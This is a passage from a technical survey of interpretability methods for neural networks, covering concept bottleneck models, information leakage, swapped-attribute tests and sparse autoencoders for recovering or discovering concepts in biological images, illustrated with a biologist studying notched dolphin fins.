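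The objections are about how much this makes understandable. *Media Monitor* reports that Chris Potts of Stanford University considers the essay little more than a hunch. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) measured how many neurons 23 open language models need for each token (a word or piece of a word) to keep their prediction error from rising by more than 2.9%. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number needed rose from about 14,000 to 286,000. Even if each of those neurons has a clear meaning, an explanation that lists them all would be too long for anyone to read.

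Another problem for a scientist is that a second network trained on the same photographs has its own neurons and may have a different architecture. The biologist could train her network several times, match neurons across runs by how closely their activations agree on new photographs, and check whether the one that seemed to detect notches has a counterpart in every run.

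## Do concept detectors respond to the concept they are named after?

A neuron or direction that reappears in every training run may still respond to something other than notches. Human labels don't rule this out either, because a detector trained on photographs marked "notched" can do well by responding to anything that usually accompanies a notch, such as the scars of an old animal. It would make few mistakes on similar photographs, so the biologist would have no reason to doubt that it detects notches.

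A concept score can fail to match its name in two ways. The score may carry information about the target that isn't part of the concept, which is called leakage, or the detector may compute the score from the wrong evidence in the image. A model can have either fault without the other.

### Measuring leakage

Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues (2025), in *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models*, illustrate leakage with two yes-or-no concepts and a target that is 1 if at least one of them is present. Suppose that each concept is present in half of the images, independently of the other, and that a bottleneck model gives these scores for concept 1:

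| Concept 1 | Concept 2 | Target | Score for concept 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| absent | absent | 0 | 0.1 |
| absent | present | 1 | 0.4 |
| present | either | 1 | 0.9 |

With a cut-off of 0.5, the model classifies concept 1 correctly every time. But its score also determines the target, because a score of 0.1 always means the target is 0 and any higher score means it is 1. The true value of concept 1 does not determine the target when the concept is absent.

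Parisini and colleagues measure this excess. If c is the true concept, ĉ the score and Y the target, then

leakage = max(0, [I(ĉ; Y) − I(c; Y)] / H(Y))

where I is the information that one variable gives about another and H(Y) is the information needed to settle the target. In the example, H(Y) is 0.81 bits. The true concept supplies 0.31 of them and the score supplies all 0.81, so the leakage is 0.62 on a scale from 0 to 1.

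A model can predict concepts accurately even when its concept scores carry other information. Parisini and colleagues trained two models on artificial pictures of simple shapes, and both predicted essentially every concept and target correctly. The researchers then replaced the concept scores passed to each final classifier with the true concepts. One model still did as well as a classifier trained on the true concepts, but the other, which had given the concept labels a tenth of the weight, fell 67 percentage points short. Its final classifier had learned to use information that the true concepts don't contain.

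### How researchers discovered the problem

*Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?* (Margeloiu, Ashman and Bhatt, 2021) examined what the concept scores responded to in the images and found nothing that corresponded to the concepts. It also showed leakage in joint training, where the concept scores adapt to the target. Koh and colleagues had seen a sign of leakage in 2020, when giving one of their joint models the true concept values made it slightly worse.

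Mahinpei and colleagues then found leakage in sequential training, where the concept model is trained without the target. Their paper, *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models* (2021), attributes it to soft scores, which can take any value between 0 and 1. A score of 0.7 instead of 0.9 may reflect blur or an unusual pose, and the final classifier can use that information. *Towards learning to explain with concept bottleneck models* (2022) illustrates that a target can leak even through unrelated concepts. In the same year, Havasi, Parbhoo and Doshi-Velez proposed a model that passes on only yes-or-no ("hard") concepts and predicts them one after another, so that later decisions can take earlier ones into account.

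### Ninety-eight per cent on concepts, ten per cent on the task

Most later papers still judged bottleneck models by accuracy alone, so Alshami, Agnihotri and colleagues (2026) tested three models with hard concepts and three with soft concepts on properties besides accuracy in *CBM-Bench*. They used the familiar bird photographs and two collections in which people had outlined parts of animals and objects.

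| Images | Classes | Concepts | Hard models: concepts | Hard models: task | Soft models: concepts | Soft models: task | Ordinary network: task |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Birds | 200 | 112 | 96% | 72–73% | 72–96% | 70–74% | 73% |
| PartImageNet | 158 | 40 | 98% | 9–10% | 98–99% | 71–75% | 77% |
| Pascal-Part | 20 | 89 | 96–97% | 52–70% | 77–96% | 80–83% | 89% |

On PartImageNet, a classifier given the true yes-or-no concepts reached only about 12% accuracy, because the 40 parts used as concepts, such as "quadruped head" and "car side mirror", belong to just 11 kinds of thing. If all classes were equally common, guessing the class from the kind alone would be right 7% of the time, and knowing which parts are visible adds a little. The hard models therefore do nearly as well as their concepts allow. Roughly 60 percentage points of the soft models' accuracy must come from information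 that the true labels lack.

The accuracy figures don't show what that information is. Some of it may be fairly harmless. A soft score for "quadruped tail" could rise with the length of the tail, which is a fact about tails that a yes-or-no label leaves out. The score could also depend on how much of the tail is in view. Or the model may give 0.97 to one species and 0.99 to another, so that the tail score encodes the species. In all three cases, "it has a quadruped's head and tail" can't explain why the model chose one four-legged species over the others.

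Alshami and colleagues measured almost no leakage in the hard models and more in the soft ones, though less than they had expected. They measured each score separately, which may understate the total leakage. Identifying one of 158 equally common classes takes 7.3 bits. Forty scores could together supply all 7.3 bits if each carried 0.18 extra bits, and each would then have a leakage of only 0.025.

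When concepts were deleted in order of their influence on the prediction, the hard models' accuracy on birds collapsed quickly. The concept embedding model, which describes each concept with 16 numbers, kept much of its accuracy. Its evidence was therefore spread over many concepts, and a short explanation would have left most of that evidence out.

Bottlenecks that take their concepts from text have the same weakness. *Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) scrambles the concept values, which should reduce a model to guessing if it relies on what its concepts mean. In its tests, the label-free bottleneck of Oikarinen and colleagues leaks strongly. Schmalwasser and colleagues found that random directions can do nearly as well as named ones, and *Concept Flow Models* (2026) gives a mathematical reason. If a linear classifier can separate the classes using d activations, scores along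 a number of random directions proportional to d are very likely to keep them separable, because together the scores preserve the activations.

### When leakage does no harm

Espinosa Zarlenga (2026), in *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models*, replies that lists of concepts are rarely complete, so a model without leakage is often too inaccurate to use. His main example is a model with 22 named bird attributes and 500 unnamed units. It identified 73.3% of the birds, against 47.6% for an independent bottleneck limited to the same attributes, and detected those attributes about equally well. The five inputs that mattered most for each species were nearly the same in both models. He achieved this by penalising errors that remain after someone has corrected all the concepts.

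Verghese, Soelistyo and colleagues (2026), in *Harmful Partial Interventions and Benign Leakage in Concept-based Models*, prove that a model can meet one of Espinosa Zarlenga's two conditions for harmless leakage exactly, and the other as closely as one likes, and correcting a concept can still increase the model's error by any amount. They also point out that people usually correct only a few concepts, and if two mistakes cancel each other out, fixing just one makes the prediction worse. To address this, they add a further penalty on any single correction that increases the error.

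The biologist can ignore much of this dispute if she estimates E[Y | C] with a separate detector, because the model that predicts survival can then use any features. She still needs that detector to respond to notches, and she would be wrong to read the final classifier's weights as facts about notches, or a soft score as the size of a notch.

### Birds with one attribute swapped

A blue jay normally has a blue crown, so photographs of blue jays can't show whether a "blue crown" detector looks at the crown. In *SUB*, Bader, Girrbach and colleagues (2025) generated pictures of birds with one attribute changed, such as a blue jay with a yellow crown. An image generator prompted for such a bird tends to produce an ordinary blue jay, so they generated two images at once from the same random noise, one of a blue jay and one of another bird with a yellow crown, and tied the images together in the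 early steps wherever they were similar.

The filtered set contained 38,400 images of 33 species, and people who checked a sample found the intended attribute in 98.9% of cases. In the original photographs, when the species labels used to train bottleneck models mark an attribute as present, the label for the individual photograph agrees only 57.5% of the time.

| | Ordinary photographs, all attributes | Detects the new attribute | Reports the old attribute as absent |
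|---|---|---|---|
| Independent bottleneck | 96.7% | 40.8% | 51.6% |
| Joint bottleneck | 96.9% | 34.3% | 54.0% |
| Concept embedding model | 81.3% | 45.7% | 87.2% |
| People | 82.5% | 94.0% | 96.8% |

Every bottleneck model detected the new attribute in fewer than half of the images. This is partly to be expected, since most attributes are absent from most birds and a cautious detector will often answer "no". But caution can't explain why the independent bottleneck reported the removed attribute in 48% of the images and the new one in only 41%. It behaved as if it had recognised a blue jay and then listed the attributes of blue jays. Its training encouraged this by giving every bird of a species the same labels. Models trained on labels for individual photographs did no better, detecting the new attribute in at most 32.8% of images, though those labels are noisy. Alshami and colleagues repeated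 the test with their six models, which detected the new attribute in 28% to 34% of images.

The generated pictures might confuse networks in ways that people don't notice. But Bader and colleagues kept a species only if a separate bird classifier had recognised it in all 20 of its test pictures.

CLIP and its relatives did better. Given a list of alternatives such as crown colours, the best of them chose the new attribute in 46.8% of images, compared with 92.4% for people and 9.3% for guessing. The models also chose the removed attribute two to three times as often as chance. So they respond partly to the attribute and partly to the kind of bird, which is consistent with the small difference Kazmierczak and colleagues found between pictures with and without a given part.

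### Looking in the right place

A second test locates the evidence for a score within the image. Alshami and colleagues computed an attribution map for each concept and measured what share of its positive values fell inside the hand-drawn outline of the part. If the attribution were spread evenly over the image, this share would equal the fraction of the image the part covers, which serves as a baseline. The last column gives that fraction, averaged over the concepts using their figures for the training images.

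| Images | Share inside the outline (Grad-CAM) | Share inside the outline (Guided Grad-CAM) | Average area of a part |
|---|---|---|---|
| PartImageNet | 11–17% | 20–23% | 7% |
| Pascal-Part | 6–7% | 8–10% | 5% |

On Pascal-Part, the simpler type of map was hardly more concentrated on the part than an even spread would be, although all but one of the models detected at least 95% of the concepts correctly. The hard models did no better than the soft ones. The shares on the part were higher for the birds, at 26% to 40% and 53% to 68%.

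Attribution maps are imperfect, and different types of map gave different results for which models used the right part of the image, so the figures are a poor guide for choosing a model. Using the surroundings is also sometimes reasonable, since telling a left ear from a right one requires seeing the rest of the head. The swapped attributes are stronger evidence because they don't depend on maps.

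### How the examples bend a concept direction

Concept directions for an existing network go wrong for a similar reason, and simple arithmetic shows how. Suppose that in some layer a notch adds 1 along the first axis and a scar adds 3 along the second, because scars cover more of the picture. Of the notched dolphins, 80% have scars, compared with 30% of the others. The difference between the average activations of the two groups is

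(1, 3 × (0.8 − 0.3)) = (1, 1.5)

A dolphin with only a notch scores 1 along this "notch" direction and a dolphin with only a scar scores 4.5, so the detector would rank the scarred dolphin above the notched one.

The comparison photographs matter as much as the notched ones. If the biologist contrasts notched dolphins with random pictures of streets and kitchens, the direction includes everything that separates dolphins from kitchens. If she uses unnotched dolphins, 80% of which have scars, the second term vanishes and the direction becomes (1, 0). Training a linear classifier instead of subtracting averages also helps if enough photographs show one property without the other. Full bottleneck models have the same difficulty, and Bader and colleagues cite earlier work in which such models struggled with highly correlated attributes.

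### Testing names that came afterwards

A feature found without labels has no true values to compare it with, so Alshami and colleagues tested whether the image regions that activate it most strongly look alike. They took the top 15 images for each feature, described the highlighted regions with DINOv2 and checked whether the descriptions fell into separate clusters. On a collection of everyday photographs, counting even weakly separated clusters, 33% and 39% of features met this test in two models built on Matryoshka autoencoders, compared with 62% for *Discover-then-Name*. The measure agreed moderately with the judgements of 45 people (correlation 0.51).

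A feature with a consistent look can still have the wrong name, because several properties may occupy the same patch. Gu, Beattie and colleagues (2026), in *From Activation to Intervention*, describe two features that respond to nearly the same birds in the same places. To tell them apart, they change one feature and turn the result back into a picture. If h is the activation for a patch, z the amount of the feature in it and w the feature's direction, the new activation is

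h′ = h + (γ − 1) z w

Setting γ to 0 removes the feature, and setting it to 2 doubles it. A decoder then generates an image from the altered activations. In the example, one feature controlled whether a pattern appeared and the other controlled its density.

In a test of how much such pictures help, a multimodal model received different kinds of evidence about a feature and had to choose which of two similar photographs activated the feature more. Random guessing would be right 50% of the time.

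| Evidence about the feature | Birds | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Written description | 62.8% | 74.1% |
| Images with high scores | 66.3% | 74.7% |
| Images with high scores, plus altered images | 68.2% | 71.4% |
| Images with high and low scores | 73.0% | 76.9% |
| Images with high and low scores, plus altered images | 74.8% | 76.2% |

For fine distinctions between birds, a description in words was only modestly better than guessing. This is a reason to be cautious about automatic naming, though the photographs were chosen to be hard to tell apart and the model may have overlooked details. When high-scoring and low-scoring examples were already shown, adding altered images improved results by about two points for birds and not at all for ImageNet. Showing low-scoring images helped far more and takes no extra work. Altered images are most useful for checking a particular name. For example,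 the name "notch" is wrong if raising that detector's score makes a fin paler but leaves its edge intact.

### When a stand-in is good enough

The philosopher Florian Boge argued in 2023 that neural networks succeed in science partly because they develop "functional concept proxies", internal structures that give a network some of the abilities people get from concepts. A proxy may provide those abilities without being the concept, and it may represent something that no researcher would recognise.

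A mercury thermometer measures the length of a column of liquid as a stand-in for temperature, which works because the length follows the temperature wherever people use the instrument. A concept detector can also rely on a stand-in, as long as the link holds in the comparison the scientist wants to make. A detector that detects blue crowns by recognising blue jays is good enough for mapping where blue-crowned species live, but it can't show whether crown colour affects survival among blue jays, because its output is the same for all of them.

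A detector can be highly accurate even if it responds to a different concept from the one it is named after. Suppose that half of the dolphins are old, that 80% of the old ones and 20% of the young ones have notches, and that 10% of old and 2% of young dolphins die in a year, whether or not they have notches. The true death rates are 8.4% with a notch and 3.6% without. A "notch" detector that responds to old age is right about notches 80% of the time, but using it produces estimated death rates of 10% and 2%, a gap of 8 points instead of 4.8. If the biologist then compares animals of the same age to see whether notches themselves matter, the detector can't help her.

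### Repairs and what they cost

Hard concepts stop leakage where the scores enter the final classifier. They barely reduce accuracy on the birds, but they lower it by at least 10 points on Pascal-Part and remove nearly all of it on PartImageNet, so they suit tasks for which the concept vocabulary is nearly complete. They don't make detectors respond to the concepts they are named after. In the swap test, the hard models detected the new attribute in only 31% to 34% of images.

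Milder remedies keep soft scores but limit the information they can carry. *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) trains each score to be predictable from its own concept. In *CBM-Bench*, this model still reached 72% on PartImageNet, so much other information got through, at least with the settings used there. *Concepts' Information Bottleneck Models* (2026) penalises information about the image while preserving information about the target, and reports less leakage and higher accuracy. But it measured leakage with two older metrics that, according to Parisini and colleagues, are high even for hard models, which can't leak.

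Researchers can address misplaced evidence by training the detector on outlined parts or by cropping each photograph to the relevant part first. Outlines take much longer to produce than yes-or-no labels, and few collections have them. Cropping to the fin takes less work and removes the boat and the water, but a scar on the fin stays in the picture, so the detector can still respond to the scar instead of the intended property.

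Controlled edits address that problem by changing one property and leaving the rest alone. Researchers can test a detector on the edited images, or add them to its training images so that scars no longer predict notches. Bader and colleagues had to generate about 740,000 pictures to keep 38,400, and nearly half of the planned combinations of bird and attribute failed the checks. The method also needs a generator that can draw the concept, which is doubtful for an unusual injury.

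A biologist who follows the same animals for years may already have photos that serve as natural edits, showing the same animal before and after a change. If a dolphin acquired a notch between two summers, she can compare the notch detector's scores for the two years, using dolphins that stayed intact over the same period to allow for ageing and changes in the light. A detector that only recognises the individual dolphin will give it the same score in both years. She needs perhaps a few dozen such pairs, and has to keep them out of the training data.

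## How well each route recovers known concepts and finds unknown ones

A biologist who wants to count notches can label some photographs, train a detector and test it on animals photographed before and after an injury. If she wants to know what else distinguishes the dolphins that die young, she has nothing to label yet. Peng, Movva and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that these two jobs call for different tools, and that sparse autoencoders (SAEs) are mainly useful for the second. (Three of them also wrote the theory of atomic features.)

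### Concepts as inputs and concepts as outputs

Peng and colleagues distinguish tasks that use a concept the researcher already has, such as checking whether a text mentions dogs, from tasks that look for an unknown concept, such as finding what the headlines that attract the most readers have in common. They drew this distinction because SAEs had just done badly in two large tests, both on text.

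Kantamneni and others (2025) collected 113 yes-or-no tasks, such as whether a name belongs to a basketball player. They trained one classifier on a language model's activations and another on a sparse autoencoder's (SAE's) code for the same activations. The SAE version didn't do better, even when examples were scarce, classes were unbalanced or some labels were wrong. Wu and others (2025) tested 500 concepts and found that four simple methods, including an ordinary labelled probe and asking a language model, detected them better than an SAE did. After these results, Google DeepMind's interpretability team gave SAE research a lower priority.

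Peng and colleagues attribute the detection results to the information an SAE discards. An SAE computes its code from the activation, so the code can't contain anything about the concept that the activation lacks, and the imperfect reconstruction shows that some information is lost. A probe on the activation has access to all the information in it. This argument isn't specific to text, so the same should hold for images, but this needs to be tested with image experiments.

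A probe can't find a new concept because someone has to label examples of the concept first. Movva and others (2025) trained an SAE on headlines, picked the features that predicted how many readers engaged with them, and had a language model describe those features. More of the resulting hypotheses were statistically significant than those from topic models or direct prompting, and raters found them more helpful. Errors also matter less when the goal is to find concepts. A feature that misses half of all surprising headlines can still lead researchers to the concept of surprise, and they can then label the headlines for it and discard the SAE's scores.

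Here, a concept is "unknown" if the researcher doesn't know that it answers her question, though she may already know the concept itself. An SAE that pointed the biologist to notches would have found an unknown concept, even though notches are in her field guide. Finding a mark that no biologist has described is harder, and success with headlines is little evidence that an SAE can do it.

The division between the two routes is also less strict than it first seemed. The title of the 2025 version advised against using SAEs to act on known concepts. The 2026 version drops that advice from its title and mentions newer work in which SAEs compare better on such tasks.

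### Rediscovering objects and fish anatomy

*Towards Open-Ended Visual Scientific Discovery with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) is the fullest test of SAEs as a discovery tool for biological images. Beattie, Stevens and colleagues took concepts that people had already outlined in the images, trained the SAE without the outlines, and checked whether it had a direction for each concept.

They trained SAEs with 16,384 directions on the activations of DINOv3, a newer relative of DINOv2, for 100 million ImageNet image patches. The hidden concepts were the 151 classes in ADE20K, a collection of everyday scenes with labels such as "person" and "toilet". For each class, they used the labels to choose the single direction that best predicted it, then ranked patches of new images by their score for that direction.

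Average precision measures how near the top of the ranking the correct patches come. For each correct patch, we calculate what share of the patches from the top of the ranking down to it are correct, and then average these shares. If the only two correct patches rank first and fourth, the average precision is (1/1 + 2/4)/2 = 0.75.

| Method | Mean average precision | Classes reaching at least 0.3 |
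|---|---|---|
| Clustering | 0.031 | 2.6% |
| Principal components | 0.093 | 7.9% |
| Semi-non-negative factorisation | 0.088 | 7.9% |
| SAE with ReLU | 0.224 | 26.4% |
| SAE, Matryoshka with TopK | 0.389 | 57.6% |

The ReLU version used about 379 directions per patch, more than the 256 allowed for principal components. The best version used only 64, so its advantage doesn't come from using more directions. Performance depended heavily on the underlying network. When Beattie and colleagues applied the best SAE recipe to a network trained on images with text, the mean average precision fell to 0.110.

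Sparsity had helped in an earlier study too. In *Unsupervised Interpretable Basis Extraction for Concept-Based Visual Explanations*, Doumanoglou, Asteriadis and Zarpalas (2023) looked for a way to rotate a layer so that each position in an image counts as positive for only a few directions. The rotated directions matched labelled concepts better than the original units did. So although Bau and colleagues had found that units match concepts better than random directions do, units are not the best axes.

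Beattie and colleagues trained on 56,300 unlabelled fish images and tested on about 4,600 others, in which people had outlined ten body parts. The mean average precision was 0.543, and seven of the ten parts reached 0.3. The SAE had clear directions for the head, the eye and the dorsal fin. Parts that covered more patches were easier to recover, and rare ones were much harder. Notches are therefore likely to be hard to recover, because few fins have them and they cover only a patch or two. Beattie and colleagues suggest collecting more data or sampling the rare cases on purpose. A biologist could also crop her photographs to the fin so that a notch fills more of the picture.

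These scores are for the best of 16,384 directions for each concept, and finding that direction required labels. The comparison also includes only unsupervised methods, so it doesn't show how far the SAE falls short of a detector trained on the same outlines.

### Ranking features for butterflies that mimic each other

Without labels for the concept, researchers need another way to choose among the directions. Beattie and colleagues propose ranking the directions by how well they separate two groups relevant to the question. They tried this on *Heliconius erato* and *Heliconius melpomene*, two butterfly species that have evolved almost identical wing patterns. Biologists can already tell the species apart by small details, so the results could be checked against those details.

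They trained SAEs on 24,800 butterfly photographs and gave each photograph one score per feature, the highest value on any patch. For a pair of subspecies with n1 and n2 photographs, they then computed

selectivity = 2 × | U/(n1 n2) − 0.5 |

Here U is the Mann–Whitney statistic, the number of pairs of photographs, one from each subspecies, in which the photograph from the first subspecies has the higher score. With ten photographs of each there are 100 pairs. If the first subspecies scores higher in 90 of them, selectivity is 2 × 0.4 = 0.8. It is also 0.8 if the first subspecies scores higher in only 10, because a mark's absence from one subspecies is as informative as its presence. A feature unrelated to the subspecies would have a selectivity of about 0.

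A co-author who specialises in these wing patterns examined the five highest-ranked features for each of three pairs of mimics. In each pair, the top feature matched a known diagnostic trait: the fringe of the hindwing, the shape of the rays on it, or the position of a red patch on the forewing. Three to five of the top five features in each pair matched known traits. This required only subspecies names as labels. The ranking also revealed a labelling error, as the photograph labelled *melpomene* with the highest score for ray shape showed an *erato*.

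Beattie and colleagues stress that this is rediscovery. They chose it because nobody can check results against traits that are still unknown. But this means a feature that matches no known trait counts as a failure, even though only such a feature could be new. Up to two of the top five features matched no known trait, and each might be an undescribed trait, a quirk of the photographs or an accident.

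When there are thousands of features and few animals, some features may well separate the groups by chance. With five photographs per group, a feature of pure noise separates them perfectly in 2 of the 252 possible orderings, so about 130 of 16,384 independent noise features would get a selectivity of 1. With twenty photographs per group, the expected number is practically zero. The biologist may have thousands of pictures but only a handful of dolphins that died, and repeated pictures of the same animal don't count as separate cases.

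### Rebuilding labelled directions from unlabelled ones

The ADE20K test asks for one direction per concept. *A Geometric Unification of Concept Learning with Concept Cones* allows several to work together. For each direction v in a labelled bottleneck model, it looks for non-negative amounts α of the SAE's directions D that minimise

‖v − αD‖² + λ Σ_j α_j

where the second term keeps the number of directions small. Coverage is the squared length of the rebuilt directions divided by that of the labelled ones. All the points that non-negative sums can reach form a cone, which gives the paper its title.

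Suppose an SAE has only the directions (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8), and ignore the penalty. A labelled direction (0.8, 0.6) lies between them and equals 0.35 times the first plus 0.75 times the second, so its coverage is 1. A labelled direction (0, 1) lies outside the cone, where the nearest point is 0.8 times the second direction, so the labelled direction's coverage is 0.64.

As a check, the paper compares trained SAEs with SAEs whose weights are still random. These are the results for DINOv2:

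| Images and SAE | Coverage | Prediction of concept scores (R²) | Agreement on the top 20 (F1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Birds, trained | 0.14 | 0.86 | 0.12 |
| Birds, random | 0.74 | 0.77 | 0.09 |
| ImageNet, trained | 0.01 | 0.77 | 0.15 |
| ImageNet, random | 0.87 | 0.27 | 0.05 |

Random SAEs have far better coverage because their directions are spread throughout the space. With twice as many random directions as dimensions, as here, there is a 50% chance that their non-negative sums reach every point in the space. High coverage therefore doesn't show that an SAE has found anything, and the paper warns against interpreting it on its own.

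The R² column shows how well a linear formula predicts the bottleneck's concept scores from the SAE's entire code. Training the SAE makes a large difference on ImageNet, but on the birds a random SAE does nearly as well as a trained one. The R² on the birds therefore comes mostly from DINOv2's activations, which already contain the information.

For the last column, the paper matches each of the 20 most active SAE entries to the labelled concept it correlates with most, then compares these concepts with the bottleneck's own top 20. Agreement is low even after training. The code contains much of the information about wings and beaks, but this information is spread over many entries, so a biologist can't expect to find a single entry for "wing".

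The reference is a weak point because it is a joint bottleneck model. In the test by Bader and colleagues, this type of model detected a swapped attribute in only about a third of the altered birds. An SAE with a good direction for blue crowns might disagree with such a model because the model is wrong. The paper acknowledges that bottlenecks aren't ground truth.

### Comparing dictionaries with people's annotations

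*Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* (Klotz, Dantas et al., 2026) compares SAE entries directly with human annotations, without a bottleneck. It treats each entry as on or off and allows up to three entries to stand for one concept. The concept counts as present if any of those entries is on.

This helps when an SAE has split a concept into special cases. Suppose ten photographs show a notch. One entry is on for six of them and no other photographs, which gives it an F1 score of 0.75. Another is on for the remaining four and for one photograph without a notch, and scores 0.53. Together they find all ten with one false alarm, for a score of 0.95. Klotz and colleagues give the example of a "striped belly" that is split between an entry for stripes and one for bellies. Their rule wouldn't repair that split, because it can't require both properties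 at once and would accept every belly and every stripe.

They trained four types of SAE, with dictionaries of 128 to 4,096 entries, on whole-image embeddings from CLIP and DINOv2, and compared them with labelled probes on the same embeddings. Every type did much worse than the probes on the bird attributes, so SAEs are weaker at recovering known concepts in images as well as in text, where this was first seen. Small training sets may explain part of the gap, because two types of SAE got worse at reconstructing new bird photographs as the dictionary grew, which is a sign of overfitting.

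An entry can also match a concept because it responds to something that often appears with it. One entry matched to "sports ball" responded most strongly to four tennis scenes, not all of which showed a ball. Purple underparts are very rare, and none of the four birds that scored highest for them had them. To catch such cases, Klotz and colleagues used an image editor to make pairs of images that differ in one respect. They kept 2,933 pairs of birds with one attribute changed and 2,534 pairs of scenes with one kind of object removed.

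If an edit turns a plain breast into a spotted one, the entries for "spotted" should switch on and those for "plain" should switch off. The score is the average change in the "spotted" entries minus the average change in the "plain" entries, so its maximum is 2. Untrained SAEs scored close to zero, as they should. Three older measures of interpretability were less reliable, and one rated an untrained SAE above the trained ones.

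Larger dictionaries tended to match the annotations better but respond to the edits worse. With TopK SAEs on the birds, matching improved up to 2,048 entries, while the response to edits peaked early and then dropped sharply. Klotz and colleagues recommend moderate sizes. Entries matched to attributes that nobody had edited still switched in 21% of cases for the birds and 12% for the scenes. Klotz and colleagues consider these rates low, but 21% would probably be too high for a biologist comparing photographs of the same dolphin from two summers.

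### Can anything else stand in for the annotations?

Annotations exist only for known concepts, so researchers want a quality measure that doesn't need them. Chiaburu, Motzkus and colleagues (2026), in *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, tried one based on prediction. A program cuts each image into 16 squares and describes them in words. A language model receives the descriptions and activations for five images that activate a feature strongly, and proposes a concept. It then uses that concept to predict the feature's activations in ten other images. The score is the correlation between the predicted and true activations.

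They tested 27 combinations of SAE, network and image collection. The SAEs reproduced 89% to 99% of the variation in the activations, but the average prediction score ranged only from 0.02 to 0.43. How well an SAE reconstructs activations therefore doesn't indicate whether people can say what its features mean. Most of the usual quality measures also didn't agree with each other or with the new one. Sparser codes tended to occur with directions that were more alike, whereas under the linear representation hypothesis one would expect sparse codes to occur with nearly perpendicular directions.

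This is weaker evidence against the hypothesis than it may seem. About half of all entries were active at once in the ReLU SAEs, and about a fifth in the TopK ones, so neither was sparse in any useful sense. The third type, with under 1% active, had prediction scores of 0.28 to 0.43. The captions can also lower a score, as Chiaburu and colleagues acknowledge, because a description of a small square may leave out what the feature responds to. Their survey of people supports the method only weakly, because it covered just two features and the correlation between people's scores and the language model's over 14 images was 0.62 (confidence interval 0.13 to 0.87).

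A biologist with an unnamed feature therefore has no score to validate it, and still has to test her own definition of it on new photographs.

### New findings from microscopes and tissue slides

Cell microscopy is a natural place to look for unknown concepts because people have few words for what they see there. In *Towards scientific discovery with dictionary learning*, Donhauser, Ulicna and colleagues (2024) took activations from a large model trained on microscope images of cells, rescaled them using images of control cells, and then learned a sparse dictionary from the result. The rescaling, known as whitening, shrinks the directions in which untreated cells vary a lot and stretches those in which they vary little, so that a treatment's small effect isn't lost among ordinary differences between cells.

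The dictionary contained features for cell types and for genetic perturbations, meaning which gene the experimenters had altered. Laboratories already record both, so these features also recover known concepts. The changes in cell shape that accompany a perturbation are a more promising source of new knowledge, because laboratories don't record them in the same way. Donhauser and colleagues also found that both the rescaling and their own learning algorithm made features more selective than those of TopK SAEs.

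In pathology, *Dissecting and directing pathology foundation models* describes a dictionary trained on more than 120 million patches of tissue from 32 types of cancer. *Learning biologically relevant features in a pathology foundation model using sparse autoencoders* finds that SAE features represent biological concepts that people can interpret. If a pathologist can interpret a feature at once, pathologists probably already had a name for it.

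A feature counts as a discovery in the stronger sense only if it leads to a property that experts had not described or had not connected with the outcome, and if that connection holds in images not used to find it. The tests on fish and butterflies produced no such discovery. Soelistyo and Lowe's formula for dividing cells does not qualify either, because biologists already knew the answer. Beattie and colleagues say they have validated an instrument and leave discoveries to later work. They also cite a report by Wang and others (2026), who announce in its title a new class of biomarkers for Alzheimer's disease, but that work used epigenetic data, not images.

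Ludwig and Mullainathan came closer with booking photographs. They found that judges treat heavy-faced defendants differently, and other people's ratings confirmed it, but they found this by altering images, not by using a dictionary. So for images, the claim that SAEs are good at finding unknown concepts rests on a plausible argument, success with text and the recovery of hidden answers.

### Fixing some concepts and leaving room for others

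The biologist rarely has to choose between knowing all her concepts and knowing none. She has a field guide and suspects that it is incomplete. Some methods add labels to an SAE without leaving it any freedom. In El Harzli, Wallner and colleagues (2026), *Supervised sparse auto-encoders for interpretable and compositional representations*, every concept has its own block of ten entries in the code, and the entries are zero whenever the concept is absent. Training then minimises

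‖X − Wσ(Y)‖

where X holds the embeddings to rebuild, Y the code with its fixed pattern of zeros, W the decoder and σ a simple function such as ReLU. No sparsity penalty is necessary, because the labels already determine which entries are zero.

El Harzli and colleagues applied this method to about 1,500 text prompts for an image generator. They replaced the block for brown hair with the one for blond and obtained blond characters with blue eyes in settings where the training prompts had no such combination. They checked more than 50 images by eye and found the right hair colour in all of them, though other parts of the picture sometimes changed too. Unlike detectors, this method can change a concept in an image. But the researchers had written the prompts themselves, so they already had the labels, and the code cannot represent a concept that nobody listed.

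A bottleneck with spare units does have room. Espinosa Zarlenga's bird model is one example, and post-hoc bottlenecks that also pass on the original activations are another. They use the extra room to predict the target better, and nothing encourages a single unnamed unit to mean anything. For discovery one would rather fill it with sparse directions, so that an activation a becomes

a ≈ z_known D_known + z_free D_free

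with D_known learned from labels and D_free from unlabelled images.

Learning the labelled and unknown directions together can work better than learning the labelled ones first. Suppose the labelled direction for "notch" is (1, 0) and an unknown mark has the direction (0.6, 0.8). A fin with only the unknown mark has the activation (0.6, 0.8). Subtracting the notch component first gives the fin a false notch score of 0.6 and leaves (0, 0.8), which does not match the new mark's direction. Fitting both parts together under a sparsity penalty avoids this error. Using only the new direction has a penalty of 1, while combining the notch direction with (0, 1) has a penalty of 0.6 + 0.8 = 1.4, so minimising the penalty gives the right answer. This fails if the mark appears only on notched fins, because a single direction for "notch and mark" then has a lower penalty than two separate ones.

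The known concepts can also help rank the features, with no change to the SAE. The biologist could use her labels for age and notches to match each dolphin that died with a survivor of the same age and number of notches, then rank the features by how often they are higher in the dead dolphin than in its match. Features that only represent age or notches would rank lower, so she could focus on the few features that those concepts don't explain.

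## Words, phonemes and animal calls in audio models

Speech is a good test for methods that look for concepts without labels, because linguists already know many of the answers. Researchers can have a program search for units in the sound alone, then use the transcripts to count its mistakes. They can't check results on animal calls this way, because nobody has a reference for what units sperm whale calls, for example, contain. To use a method on whales, they need evidence from elsewhere that it works.

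### From sound to numbers

A speech model typically receives 16,000 air pressure values for each second of sound. A steady tone of 200 vibrations per second repeats every 80 values. If the recording starts 40 values (2.5 milliseconds) earlier, every value changes sign, but nobody could hear the change.

Many models therefore start from a spectrogram, a table of the energy in each frequency band during each short interval, or frame. With 80 bands and 100 frames, one second of sound becomes 8,000 numbers. The tone appears in the spectrogram as a steady horizontal line, and delaying the tone by 2.5 milliseconds hardly changes that line.

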